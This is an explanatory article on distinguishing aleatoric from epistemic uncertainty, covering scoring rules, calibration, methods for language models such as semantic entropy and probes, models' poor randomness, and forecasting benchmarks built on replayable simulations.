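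Two doctors can label the same scan, but a patient's bone heals or fails to heal only once. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle such health outcomes, and they attribute this limit to the task itself. An election also has only one result. If a hundred pundits predict the winner, their agreement shows how pundits see the race. Researchers can get more than one result from a simulated world by running it again.

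### Scoring rules for second-order distributions

The Brier score gives a forecaster a reason to report an honest probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue that no reasonable loss similarly rewards a model for reporting an honest second-order distribution. In the setup they consider, the model reports a distribution *Q* and is scored on a single outcome, with a loss of L(Q, yes) or L(Q, no).

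The reason follows from the proof about single outcomes. If the mean of the model's real belief is *m*, its expected loss from reporting *Q* is

m × L(Q, yes) + (1 − m) × L(Q, no)

This formula depends on the belief only through *m*. A belief that puts all its probability on *p* = 50% therefore gives any report the same expected loss as a belief split equally between *p* = 0% and *p* = 100%. The same reports are best for both beliefs, so the honest report can't be the single best one in both cases.

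Several published training methods average an ordinary score over the reported distribution. With the Brier score, where lower is better, this average equals the score of the mean plus the variance of the report. If a model's evidence leaves *p* equally likely to be 20% or 80%, reporting that scores 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, while reporting exactly 50% scores 0.25, so training favours false certainty about *p*. To counter this, developers add a penalty that pushes the report towards a flat distribution. A weak penalty leaves the reports too narrow and a strong one makes them too wide, so the reported epistemic uncertainty depends partly on a setting the developer chose.

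Bengs and colleagues' theorem covers two broad types of loss, which they note aren't exhaustive. As printed, it is slightly too strong. It implies that an honest report can't even tie for best under a continuous loss that falls whenever the reported mean moves towards the outcome. The Brier score of the reported mean is such a loss, and under it an honest report ties for best with every other report that has the same mean. But a tie doesn't reward the model for reporting the spread honestly, and the argument from the mean applies to every loss.

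Bengs and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from comparing a distribution over probabilities with an outcome. A meaningful comparison would need observed probabilities, which don't exist as data. They conclude that a model needs a prior, meaning a distribution chosen before it sees any data, and that the prior influences how much epistemic uncertainty the model reports. In the X-ray example, one doctor may start out thinking that the scans are probably clear-cut, and another that they are probably ambiguous. Both will learn from single labels that half the scans are positive, but those labels will never bring them closer to agreeing on whether the scans are clear-cut or ambiguous.

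### What a calibrated record establishes

Calibration over many different one-off events is evidence of their average probability. If a forecaster gives 70% to 500 unrelated events and about 350 happen, the events' average probability was probably close to 70%, though the individual probabilities may have varied widely. *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, a 2024 paper on algorithmic fairness, criticises a related inference from a fact about groups to the degree of belief someone should have about an individual. A risk score of 70% can be calibrated in two groups even if everyone with that score has a 70% risk in one group, while in the other, half have a 40% risk and half have a 100% risk.

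Stricter tests of calibration can narrow this down. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who says 100% for each wet day and 0% for each dry one. But the first forecaster fails a test on odd days alone, because it rains on all of them or none. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a pattern that is harder to catch, in which two dry days alternate with two wet ones. Constant forecasts of 50% pass on odd days and on even days, but fail on days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains on those days. To catch such patterns, Dawid's strictest test checks every group of days that someone could pick out in advance using the forecaster's own information.

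Dawid proved in 1982 that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass all these tests, their forecasts must converge as the record grows. Frequencies alone therefore determine the probabilities in the limit, but not the probability for any particular day, because either forecaster could change the forecasts for any thousand days and still pass.

The probabilities also depend on what the forecaster knows. On days when a forecaster who knows only past rainfall says 40%, one who also knows the wind speed might say 10% or 80%, but those numbers will average 40% in the long run. If the weather is deterministic, someone with complete information would always say 0% or 100%, and 40% would still be right for the forecaster who lacked that information. Passing every test of calibration therefore doesn't show that any uncertainty is aleatoric in a deeper sense. Dawid denies that objective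 individual risks exist, but thinks a well-tested record justifies limited confidence in a forecaster's next number.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats the reference class problem as less serious. Different prediction methods may be calibrated on different sets of events, so people can choose a method expected to be calibrated on the sets they care about. This suits an insurer that covers thousands of flights, but a passenger who takes one flight still has to decide which set matters.

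A calibrated record doesn't prove that the forecaster knows anything about the subject. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that someone who knows no meteorology can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days by choosing forecasts partly at random. The randomness is essential because if the forecasts were predictable, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then miss by at least 50 points.

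The proof in Foster and Vohra's later survey treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which tries to make the forecaster look miscalibrated.

1. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could calculate the probability of rain each day and report it, rounded to a value on a fixed list. Over a long run, only a small calibration error would remain.
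2. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that when both sides have finitely many strategies and may randomise, going first is no disadvantage.
3. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that achieves the same small expected error against every sequence, without knowing what Nature will do.

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration to any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would nearly always pass. For each such test, an ignorant forecaster has a strategy for nearly always passing too. But the strategy may be impractical. Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, and much of modern cryptography depends on that being infeasible.

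Comparing forecasters is more informative. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recommend testing expertise with the Brier score. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, while one who knows the pattern scores zero. Foster and Hart also show that forecasters can gain calibration without losing expertise by replacing each planned forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same planned forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a planned forecast of 70%, they say 40%. In the long run, this removes the part of the Brier score due to miscalibration, whatever the weather does. But a forecaster's Brier score alone can't show how much room for improvement is left, because 0.25 is the best anyone can expect for a fair coin and a poor score for alternating weather.

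### Reconciling forecasters who disagree

If two calibrated forecasters give a candidate a 70% and a 55% chance of winning, the election result can't settle which number was better. But if they often disagree in this way, we can calculate how often the event happened when the first said 70% and the second said 55%, and that frequency can match at most one of the two numbers.

Roth and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for two models, A and B. They group the cases where A's probability is higher than B's by more than some margin, and separately group those where B's is higher by more than that margin. Within each group, the two average forecasts differ by more than the margin, so the observed frequency must be at least half the margin away from one of them. They find the group and model with the largest error, weighted by the number of cases, shift that model's forecasts for the group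 to remove the error, and repeat the process.

For example, suppose that on a tenth of all patients, A's forecasts average 70% and B's average 50%, and that 52% of these patients fall ill. A's forecasts were 18 points too high on average, and subtracting 18 points from each of them lowers A's Brier score by 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003. Each correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least some fixed amount, and a Brier score can't go below zero, so the corrections must end. They end only when the models nearly agree on nearly all cases. If two models disagree widely, at least one of them can therefore be improved.

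Roth and colleagues stress that their procedure guarantees that models will agree, not that they will be right. Two models that both give 50% to every X-ray already agree, whether the scans are ambiguous or clear-cut. The procedure may also leave the models disagreeing about a few patients. If Kasey is in that last 1%, it can't determine which forecast is right for him. Roth and colleagues suggest referring such cases to a panel of experts or using the forecast more favourable to the person, which is practical because there are so few of them.

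The procedure also needs many outcomes. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 1/(α³ε²) outcomes are enough to guarantee success, where *ε* is the margin and 2*α* is the share of cases on which the models may still disagree at the end. If *α* and *ε* are both 0.1, that is 100,000 outcomes. Insurers and hospitals have records of that size, but there have been only 60 US presidential elections.

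### Disputes over the definitions

The arguments so far use one definition of each kind of uncertainty, but researchers don't agree on the definitions. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought and shows that some contradict each other even in a very simple case, where a model has narrowed *p* down to either 0% or 100%, as with the clear-cut scans. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement between the remaining possibilities, as the entropy decomposition does, call the model's epistemic uncertainty maximal. Those who count the remaining possibilities call it close to minimal, because only two are left. Those who measure distance from the training data can't judge it without knowing how many similar scans the model has seen.

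The definition of aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If you fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data you collect. Some researchers count this error as aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a curve could.

Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Some correlation is expected, since a blurred picture can be both ambiguous and unlike the training data. But the aleatoric estimates also detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones, which are meant for that purpose.

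*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) attributes much of the confusion to mixing up a model's beliefs with the process that produces the data. Researchers usually calculate the entropy decomposition from the model's beliefs alone. If a model is wrongly certain that every X-ray is ambiguous, the decomposition gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, even if every scan is clear-cut. The aleatoric figure only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be very inaccurate. A check of higher-order calibration would expose this error, but it requires repeated labels for the same scan.

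Bickford Smith and colleagues instead start from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. They define uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, and its reducible part as the amount by which new data should lower that loss. Suppose an unnecessary cast carries a loss of 1 and leaving off a necessary one carries a loss of 4. If there is a 50% chance that the cast is necessary, applying it has an expected loss of 0.5 and leaving it off has an expected loss of 2, so the uncertainty is 0.5. If a more detailed scan would settle the matter, all of that uncertainty is reducible. If the new scan would be just as ambiguous, it would not reduce the uncertainty at all.

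This definition concerns how much a particular piece of information would improve a forecast, which can be tested across many cases even if each has only one outcome. A hospital can compare forecasts made with and without the detailed scan for thousands of earlier patients. This comparison can't show whether the uncertainty left after the detailed scan is irreducible.

Kirchhof and colleagues propose a similar change of focus for chatbots. Suppose a user asks for the right dose of a medicine without giving the patient's age. The chatbot can remove much of the uncertainty by asking for the age, even though the uncertainty looks irreducible given only the user's message. Kirchhof and colleagues want research on detecting such missing information, asking useful follow-up questions, and explaining the remaining uncertainty in words instead of a single number. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the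 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* makes much the same criticism but would keep the two terms as rough labels, provided that researchers also say exactly what they are measuring and for what task. The best measure can differ even between tasks as similar as detecting wrong answers and deciding when to abstain.

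## Attempts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in language models

A second label for the same X-ray can help separate ignorance from chance in a way that a single label can't. Language models seem to offer such repeats easily, because anyone can ask a model the same question a hundred times. Some attempts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty rely on these repeated answers. Others compare two models, add information to the prompt, or look for ambiguity in the question. Most of these methods work best on questions with a single right answer, where none of the uncertainty comes from chance.

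### What repeated answers measure

Asking a model again produces a new answer, but it doesn't repeat the event that the question is about. Suppose a bent coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and a model that must predict the next toss says "heads" with probability *c*. The chance that its answer is right is

0.7c + 0.3(1 − c)

For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model that always answers "heads" is right 70% of the time, while one that answers "heads" in a random 70% of its answers is right only 58% of the time. The more accurate model's answers show no uncertainty. The other model's answers vary as the coin's results do, but a model with no information about the coin could produce the same answers if it were merely biased towards the word "heads".

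In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a model's expected accuracy as the share of right answers it would give if it answered the same question endlessly. Repeated answers estimate this share. If a model solves a maths problem in 60% of its attempts, its expected accuracy is 60%, although the correct answer never changes. A forecaster who states 60% for each attempt has an expected Brier score of 0.24, all of it due to randomness in the model's answers. With an election, expected accuracy also depends on the result. If 70 of a model's 100 answers name the same candidate in a two-candidate race, 70% of the answers are right if she wins and 30% if she loses, but neither figure measures the chance she had before the vote.

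The most widely used measure of this kind is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. A second model checks which answers imply each other, and a program groups those that do.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy of the groups.

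Ten versions of "It's Paris" form one group and have zero semantic entropy, while ten different claims about an obscure protein have high semantic entropy. The measure is meant to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right variant of a protein on one attempt and a different variant on the next. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). Like self-consistency, it can't catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

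Farquhar and colleagues say they don't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They sampled all the answers from one model, so the answers differ only because of the random numbers used to pick tokens. High semantic entropy indicated ignorance in their tests because each question had one accepted answer. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a case where high semantic entropy doesn't indicate ignorance. A model may be certain of an answer but mention different supporting facts each time. Few of its replies then imply each other, so its semantic entropy is about as high as if it were guessing.

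### A larger model as the reference

The sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be equally unsure of the next word in both, but only the first case shows a lack of knowledge. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to tell such cases apart by using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. (Gustaf Ahdritz is also the first author of the work on k-snapshots.)

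"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" compares a small and a large model on the same text, at tokens where the small model is unsure, with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. If the large model's entropy is close to zero, the paper calls the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model is about as unsure as the small one, it calls the uncertainty "aleatoric-like". It then trains a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

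With Llama models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles. The small model's own entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54, because the researchers had chosen tokens with similar entropies. A probe trained on Wikipedia also worked on code (0.82) and on question-and-answer forums (0.88). The small model's activations therefore contain information about which words a better-informed model could predict.

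The researchers left out tokens where the large model was only moderately unsure, which made the task easier. When they included these tokens in a test with the 65-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

A more serious limit is that the large model can also lack relevant information. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they write "aleatoric-like". The problem is severe for one-off events. If both models finished training before an election, their training data can't include the result, and both will probably give uncertain predictions. The method would then label the uncertainty aleatoric, even if a private poll missing from the training data could have reduced it. Training a bigger model on the same text wouldn't fix this.

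### Adding an answer to the prompt

Another method, which doesn't need a larger model, relies on how new information affects answers. Being told an answer should change what a person says next if they don't know the fact, but someone who already knows that a coin is fair shouldn't change their prediction after hearing that it landed heads last time.

Ahdritz and colleagues first tested this idea on artificial questions made of bits (zeros and ones), each with a one-bit answer. For questions that opened with 0, the researchers drew the answer at random once and kept it fixed. For questions that opened with 1, they drew a new answer every time the question appeared. They trained a small language model on these questions, then tested it on examples of both kinds. At first, it gave the two possible answers about equal probability in both cases, so these probabilities did not distinguish the two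 kinds of uncertainty. The researchers then added a copy of the question and an answer to the prompt. If the question was of the fixed kind, the model moved towards that answer, whether or not it was right. If the question was of the resampled kind, the added answer did not affect the model's prediction.

This is the clearest demonstration that a language model can treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. But the opening bit indicated which kind the model faced, which ordinary questions don't do, and the model had many chances during training to learn what that bit meant.

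On real text, the researchers repeated the prompt with each of the model's most likely next tokens filled in, and measured the model's remaining uncertainty. Using the larger model's labels as before, they got an AUROC of 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and 0.61 for the 30-billion one. The method failed on another family, Pythia, where AUROC was about 0.54. It also depended on a marker that separates documents, which makes the added answer seem to come from another source. Without the marker, AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.56 in one test.

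In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a related method, iterative prompting, which puts earlier answers into the prompt and repeats the question. The method assumes that a wrong answer in the prompt will have little effect on a model that has learned the subject, while a model that hasn't will repeat it. A model that has learned several right answers should also keep its probabilities steady when one of them appears in the prompt. This assumption often fails, because models may copy text from the prompt even when they have learned the right answer.

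Wang and Holmes formalize the idea. Like Bickford Smith and colleagues, they measure epistemic uncertainty by how much new information should lower the expected loss. Here the new information is more examples in the prompt. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is 0.5 before any toss and zero after one, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.5. For a coin known to be fair, the expected loss stays at 0.5 however many tosses the prompt includes, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

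In practice, the model generates the extra examples itself, so the result depends on the model's beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the result can be too, as with the entropy decomposition.

### Clarifying the question

Sometimes a model gives different answers because the question is unclear. "Who is the president of this country?" has a different answer for each country. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), Hou, Liu and colleagues use a language model to write several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and collect answers to each clarified question.

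One method clarifies an ambiguous question in several ways, then splits the total entropy of the model's answers into two parts. It calls the disagreement between the clarified versions aleatoric and treats the average entropy remaining within each version as epistemic. These labels reverse those of the usual entropy decomposition, in which disagreement between the possibilities is epistemic. For example, suppose a question asks who the president is without naming the country. If the country is equally likely to be the US or France, and the model knows both presidents, the total entropy is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric.

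Hou and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric part could identify ambiguous questions, using 200 questions from the AmbigQA set. Its AUROC was 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking the model directly. AUROC rose to 0.898 when the clarifications came from AmbigQA itself, so much of the difficulty lies in noticing what is unclear. The method's AUROC was 0.813 on instructions that the researchers had made obviously ambiguous, which is also higher than 0.717.

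The split relies on a stated assumption that ambiguity in the input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. This assumption fails for a coin toss. "Will this fair coin land heads on its next toss?" needs no clarification, so the clarified versions are all the same and produce no disagreement. If the model answers yes half the time and no half the time, the method counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, although no fact the model could learn from its training text would reduce it. The method is useful for detecting questions that a user should rephrase, but it can't identify uncertainty that comes from chance.

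### Questions with several right answers

Most tests of uncertainty methods use questions with one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty: Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs Fails Under Ambiguity* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) tests these methods on questions with several. It adapts 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and estimates a "true" distribution of answers to each by counting how often English Wikipedia states each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 67% and 33%.

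With *t* for the true probability of an answer and *m* for the model's, they define total uncertainty as a sum over all the answers, and split it into two parts:

−Σ t log m = −Σ t log t + Σ t log (t ÷ m)

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the entropy of the true distribution. The second is epistemic uncertainty, the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If a model gives Elsa and Anna 50% each, the total is 1 bit, about 0.91 aleatoric and 0.09 epistemic.

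The researchers tested how well several methods ranked questions by this epistemic part. The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher true value, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the range of scores across the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | Adapted MAQA | Adapted AmbigQA |
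|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement between the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method performed much worse. Iterative prompting did no better than the others, even though Yadkori and colleagues designed it for questions with several answers. Disagreement between models, which many researchers treat as the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, had the best average score on trivia but fell to chance on MAQA.

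Part of the failure is unavoidable. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one third to each of three answers. If all three are right and equally common, its probabilities are perfect and its epistemic uncertainty is zero, but if only one is right, its epistemic uncertainty is about 1.58 bits. The model's output is identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the output can distinguish them. The proof that single outcomes can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty has the same structure. When each question has just one right answer, the first case can't occur, so a spread-out distribution is a reliable sign of ignorance.

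The figures may exaggerate how badly the methods do, because the "true" distribution is an odd standard for this purpose. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% has about 1.3 bits of epistemic uncertainty by this definition, though the question asks for one princess, Elsa is a correct answer, and the model may have learned that Anna is another. The definition measures how far a model's answer frequencies differ from Wikipedia's. Tomov and colleagues got similar counts from two other large collections of text, but those would have the same problem. The claim that the methods are close to random is also too strong for AmbigQA, where semantic entropy reached 0.67 with one of the base models.

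### Labels based on the model's own output

Some papers avoid the problem by defining the two kinds of uncertainty by what the model writes. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with Damani and colleagues' combination of correctness and Brier score. Its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.383 to 0.049. They then classed wrong answers as epistemic if the model gave them more than 50% confidence and as aleatoric otherwise.

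By this count, the share of aleatoric errors rose from 7.6% to 65.1%. That departs from the usual meaning of the words. Apart from ambiguous questions, errors about facts come from missing knowledge, whether the model sounds sure or not, and the training barely changed how many facts it got right. What changed was how often the model admitted that it might be wrong, which is a real improvement but not a shift from ignorance to chance. (The paper also says that a language model sorted the errors by reading the reasoning and ignoring the stated confidence, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on confidence.)

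*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) follows a more common convention. It treats the entropy of the model's output as aleatoric uncertainty, and estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much the output probabilities would change if the model's weights changed slightly. One of its tests used school maths problems, which each have one right answer and involve no chance, so both kinds of measure reflect only the model's ignorance. The "aleatoric" measures predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.78, slightly better than the "epistemic" one.

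### Tests where the chance is known

With coins and dice, researchers can specify the true distribution instead of estimating it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a survey of several kinds of miscalibration, reports that a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will state that figure when asked, but that its token probabilities don't match it. Stating the figure is easy because it is already in the prompt. A harder test would give the model a record of tosses and ask it to estimate the chance of heads.

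The mismatch is not a fault when the model has to predict the toss, but it is when a user asks the model to toss the coin, because the model should then say "heads" 70% of the time. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind of request in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They asked models to pick a number between 0 and 9 with equal probabilities, in a fresh conversation each time, and compared about a thousand answers with a uniform distribution. All four models they report on, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, failed by a very wide margin. Models tended to favour particular numbers such as 7, and often 42 when the range allowed it. The order of the options also affected the answers. Given the list "left, right, up, down, fire", one model favoured "up", but it favoured "left" and "right" when the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front.

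Attackers can exploit such biases. In one test, a model guards four servers and can inspect one at a time, while an attacker who has studied its habits picks the server it inspects least. If the model chose uniformly at random, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. Although the prompt told the models to give each server the same probability, the attacker would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time against three Gemini models.

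When the researchers supplied random numbers, the strongest models could convert them to simple target distributions, so the difficulty lies in producing the randomness rather than in understanding the task. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, and post-training seems to make it worse. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit and 31% on another, while its base model gave every digit between 5% and 14%.

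Training can also help. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters to draw numbers from 24 families of distributions. They used two methods, training either on the exact probability of each possible next token or on many random draws. For a coin with a 70% chance of heads, the first method uses the target "70% heads, 30% tails" and the second uses the results of many tosses.

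The researchers tested the models on 12 other families, including a biased coin and a choice among six outcomes with specified probabilities. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four, and the two versions worked about equally well. Some benefits carried over to ordinary requests. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B for a random city, animal or name a hundred times, the share of different answers rose from 11% to 49% with the exact targets. The main drawback was that performance on school maths problems fell substantially.

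These experiments test whether a model can act on a probability it has been given, not whether it can find the right probability for a new event or recognize that the uncertainty comes from chance. They also give a reason to distrust forecasts made by sampling a model repeatedly. If someone asks a model to imagine next year's election a thousand times and counts the winners, the count will reflect these sampling biases as well as any information the model has about the candidates.

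### "I am 70% sure" and "there is a 70% chance"

People often show which kind of uncertainty they mean by their choice of words. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) reviews evidence that people say "I am 90% sure" when they doubt their own knowledge and "I think there's a 90% chance" when they are thinking about chance. Its opening example is the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Barack Obama called bin Laden's presence there "a 55/45 situation", although he was either there or not. The raid's success also depended on chance events, such as a helicopter breaking down.

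According to Fox and Ülkümen, people think about a matter of knowledge as a single case that is true or false, and about chance as a class of possible outcomes. The phrasing also affects the number people give. They rely more on the particular case, such as how strongly they remember something, when completing "I am __% sure that...", and give more weight to how often such things happen when completing "I think there is a __% chance that...".

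Even young children seem to notice the difference. In one experiment, children aged four to six had to place trays to catch a coloured block that would fall from one of two doors. If nobody had drawn the block yet, most children put a tray under each door. If the experimenter had already drawn it but kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one door, as if making their best guess at a fact.

The two kinds of uncertainty can also lead to different probabilities from similar evidence. Someone confident that France is slightly larger than Spain should give that claim a probability close to 100%, while someone equally confident that Norway's football team is slightly stronger than Sweden's might give Norway only a 60% chance of winning a match. In one study, people expressed complete certainty more than 15 times as often about general knowledge as about upcoming basketball games.

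A researcher could test a language model with the same phrases by asking it to complete both sentences about the same football match. The test would check whether the numbers differ and whether each responds to the right evidence. Information about the teams' past results should mainly affect the number in the "chance" sentence, while a partly memorized news report of the score should mainly affect the number in the "sure" sentence.

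A test of whether a model separates the two kinds of uncertainty would have to keep the topic the same, because a model trained on human writing may have learned only that people tend to say "sure" about geography and "chance" about sport. The test could describe a football match as either taking place tomorrow or having finished last night, with the score unknown to the model. If nothing else in the description changes, the best probability is the same in both cases. A model that tracks where its uncertainty comes from should tend to use "chance" for tomorrow's match and "sure" for last night's, while one that has only learned how people talk about football would use the same phrase for both.

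## Forecasts tested in simulated worlds that can be run again

A computer can reload a saved game a thousand times and play on with new random numbers each time. The share of replays in which a war breaks out is then a measured probability for that war. Nobody can rerun a real election or war from the same starting point, so its probability can't be measured this way.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute developed this design in two papers. In June, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, had language models forecast games of Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. They continued each game only once, so a 30% forecast could be compared with only one yes-or-no outcome. They proposed replays as a later improvement, which Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) carried out in November in *FORECASTBENCH-SIM*.

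### Pausing and replaying a world

The November benchmark works as follows:

1. The researchers run a simulated world to a chosen moment and save its complete state.
2. A program writes a report on the world at that moment, with its main statistics and history.
3. A language model reads the report and forecasts what will happen next.
4. The researchers restore the saved state 1,000 times, each time with a different seed (the starting value for the random numbers), and let the world run on.

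If an earthquake strikes a city in 300 of the 1,000 replays, its probability *q* is 0.3, plus or minus about three percentage points of sampling error. The replays are in effect a k-snapshot with *k* = 1,000, except that each one shows whether an event happened instead of giving a label.

Lee and colleagues used three simulators. In Micropolis, the open-source release of the original SimCity, they ran 15 cities without a mayor. Models forecast, for example, whether a tornado or a monster would appear within three to ten game years. In Freeciv, the researchers paused eight games between five computer-run civilizations at turn 60 and replayed them to turn 210. In Starsim, which simulates a disease spreading among 5,000 people, the models forecast the number of new infections with and without a vaccination campaign.

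### Separating the forecaster's error from chance

Suppose a model gives an event a probability *f* and the replays give it *q*. The Brier score is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = f² − 2fq + q = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

For a forecast of 0.4 and a *q* of 0.3, that is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. The 0.01 comes from the forecaster's error, and the 0.21 comes from chance. Even someone who knew *q* exactly would expect a score of 0.21. Lee and colleagues subtract the chance part and call the rest the excess score.

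Without replays, chance hides an error of this size. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, while a perfect forecast of 30% scores 0.49 or 0.09. The perfect forecast's score is lower, and so better, by only 0.01 on average. That difference would reach twice its sampling error only after about 340 independent questions like this one, whereas with replays the error is visible on a single question.

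For rare events, the excess Brier score isn't sensitive enough. If an event has a probability of 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% both have an excess of 0.000081, although the lower forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. The researchers therefore score rare events with the logarithmic rule, for which the excess in bits is

q log₂(q ÷ f) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − f)]

This gives about 0.020 bits for the forecast of 0.1% and 0.004 for the forecast of 1.9%. Replays also produce many examples of rare events, which helps address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that good scores on ordinary questions are little evidence of skill with small probabilities. But an event that occurs in none of 1,000 replays could still have a probability of up to about 0.3%.

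### Results for 24 models

The November study tested 24 models, from Llama 4 Scout to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable. It measured their general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public benchmarks into one scale. The rank correlation between this index and forecasting skill was 0.86 over nine sets of questions.

The researchers requested the lowest reasoning setting each model supported, so the scores may understate what the models can do. When they raised the setting by one step for seven models on 200 Freeciv questions, five improved. The gains were small, and all seven still did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%.

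The table shows the results for yes-or-no questions. "Rare" means a *q* above zero and up to 5%, and "mid-range" means roughly 5% to 95%. The base rate is the average *q* of similar questions in the other worlds of the same simulator. It does not use the report, but it does use replays that the models never saw.

| Questions | Number | Average *q* | Models that beat the base rate | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
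|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, rare | 940 | 1.5% | 16 of 24 | 0.75 |
| Micropolis, mid-range | 983 | 28% | 17 of 24 | 0.80 |
| Freeciv, rare | 300 | 2% | 9 of 24 | 0.34 |
| Freeciv, mid-range | 750 | 50% | none | 0.18 |

All 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events in Micropolis. Those events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. On the mid-range questions, the best model had an excess Brier score of 0.043, so its forecasts typically missed *q* by about 21 percentage points (the square root of 0.043).

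Some overestimation is unavoidable when researchers pick questions for their low *q*. A forecaster who can't tell which of several events is the rare one should give them all a middling probability, which will be too high for the rare one. This effect can be large. The rare Freeciv events had an average *q* of 2%, but the base rate for them averaged 17% and the models' forecasts averaged 21%. Most of the models' overestimate in Freeciv may therefore come from not knowing which events were rare, rather than from a habit of exaggerating.

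The prompt's format also affected the forecasts. In another test with eight models and five cities, forecasts of rare events were 15 points too high on average when each prompt contained one question, and 7 points too high when it contained 50. Some models seem to have copied the sample answers in the instructions, one of which was 0.65. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the single-question prompts. Leaving out those answers reduced the difference between the two formats but didn't remove it.

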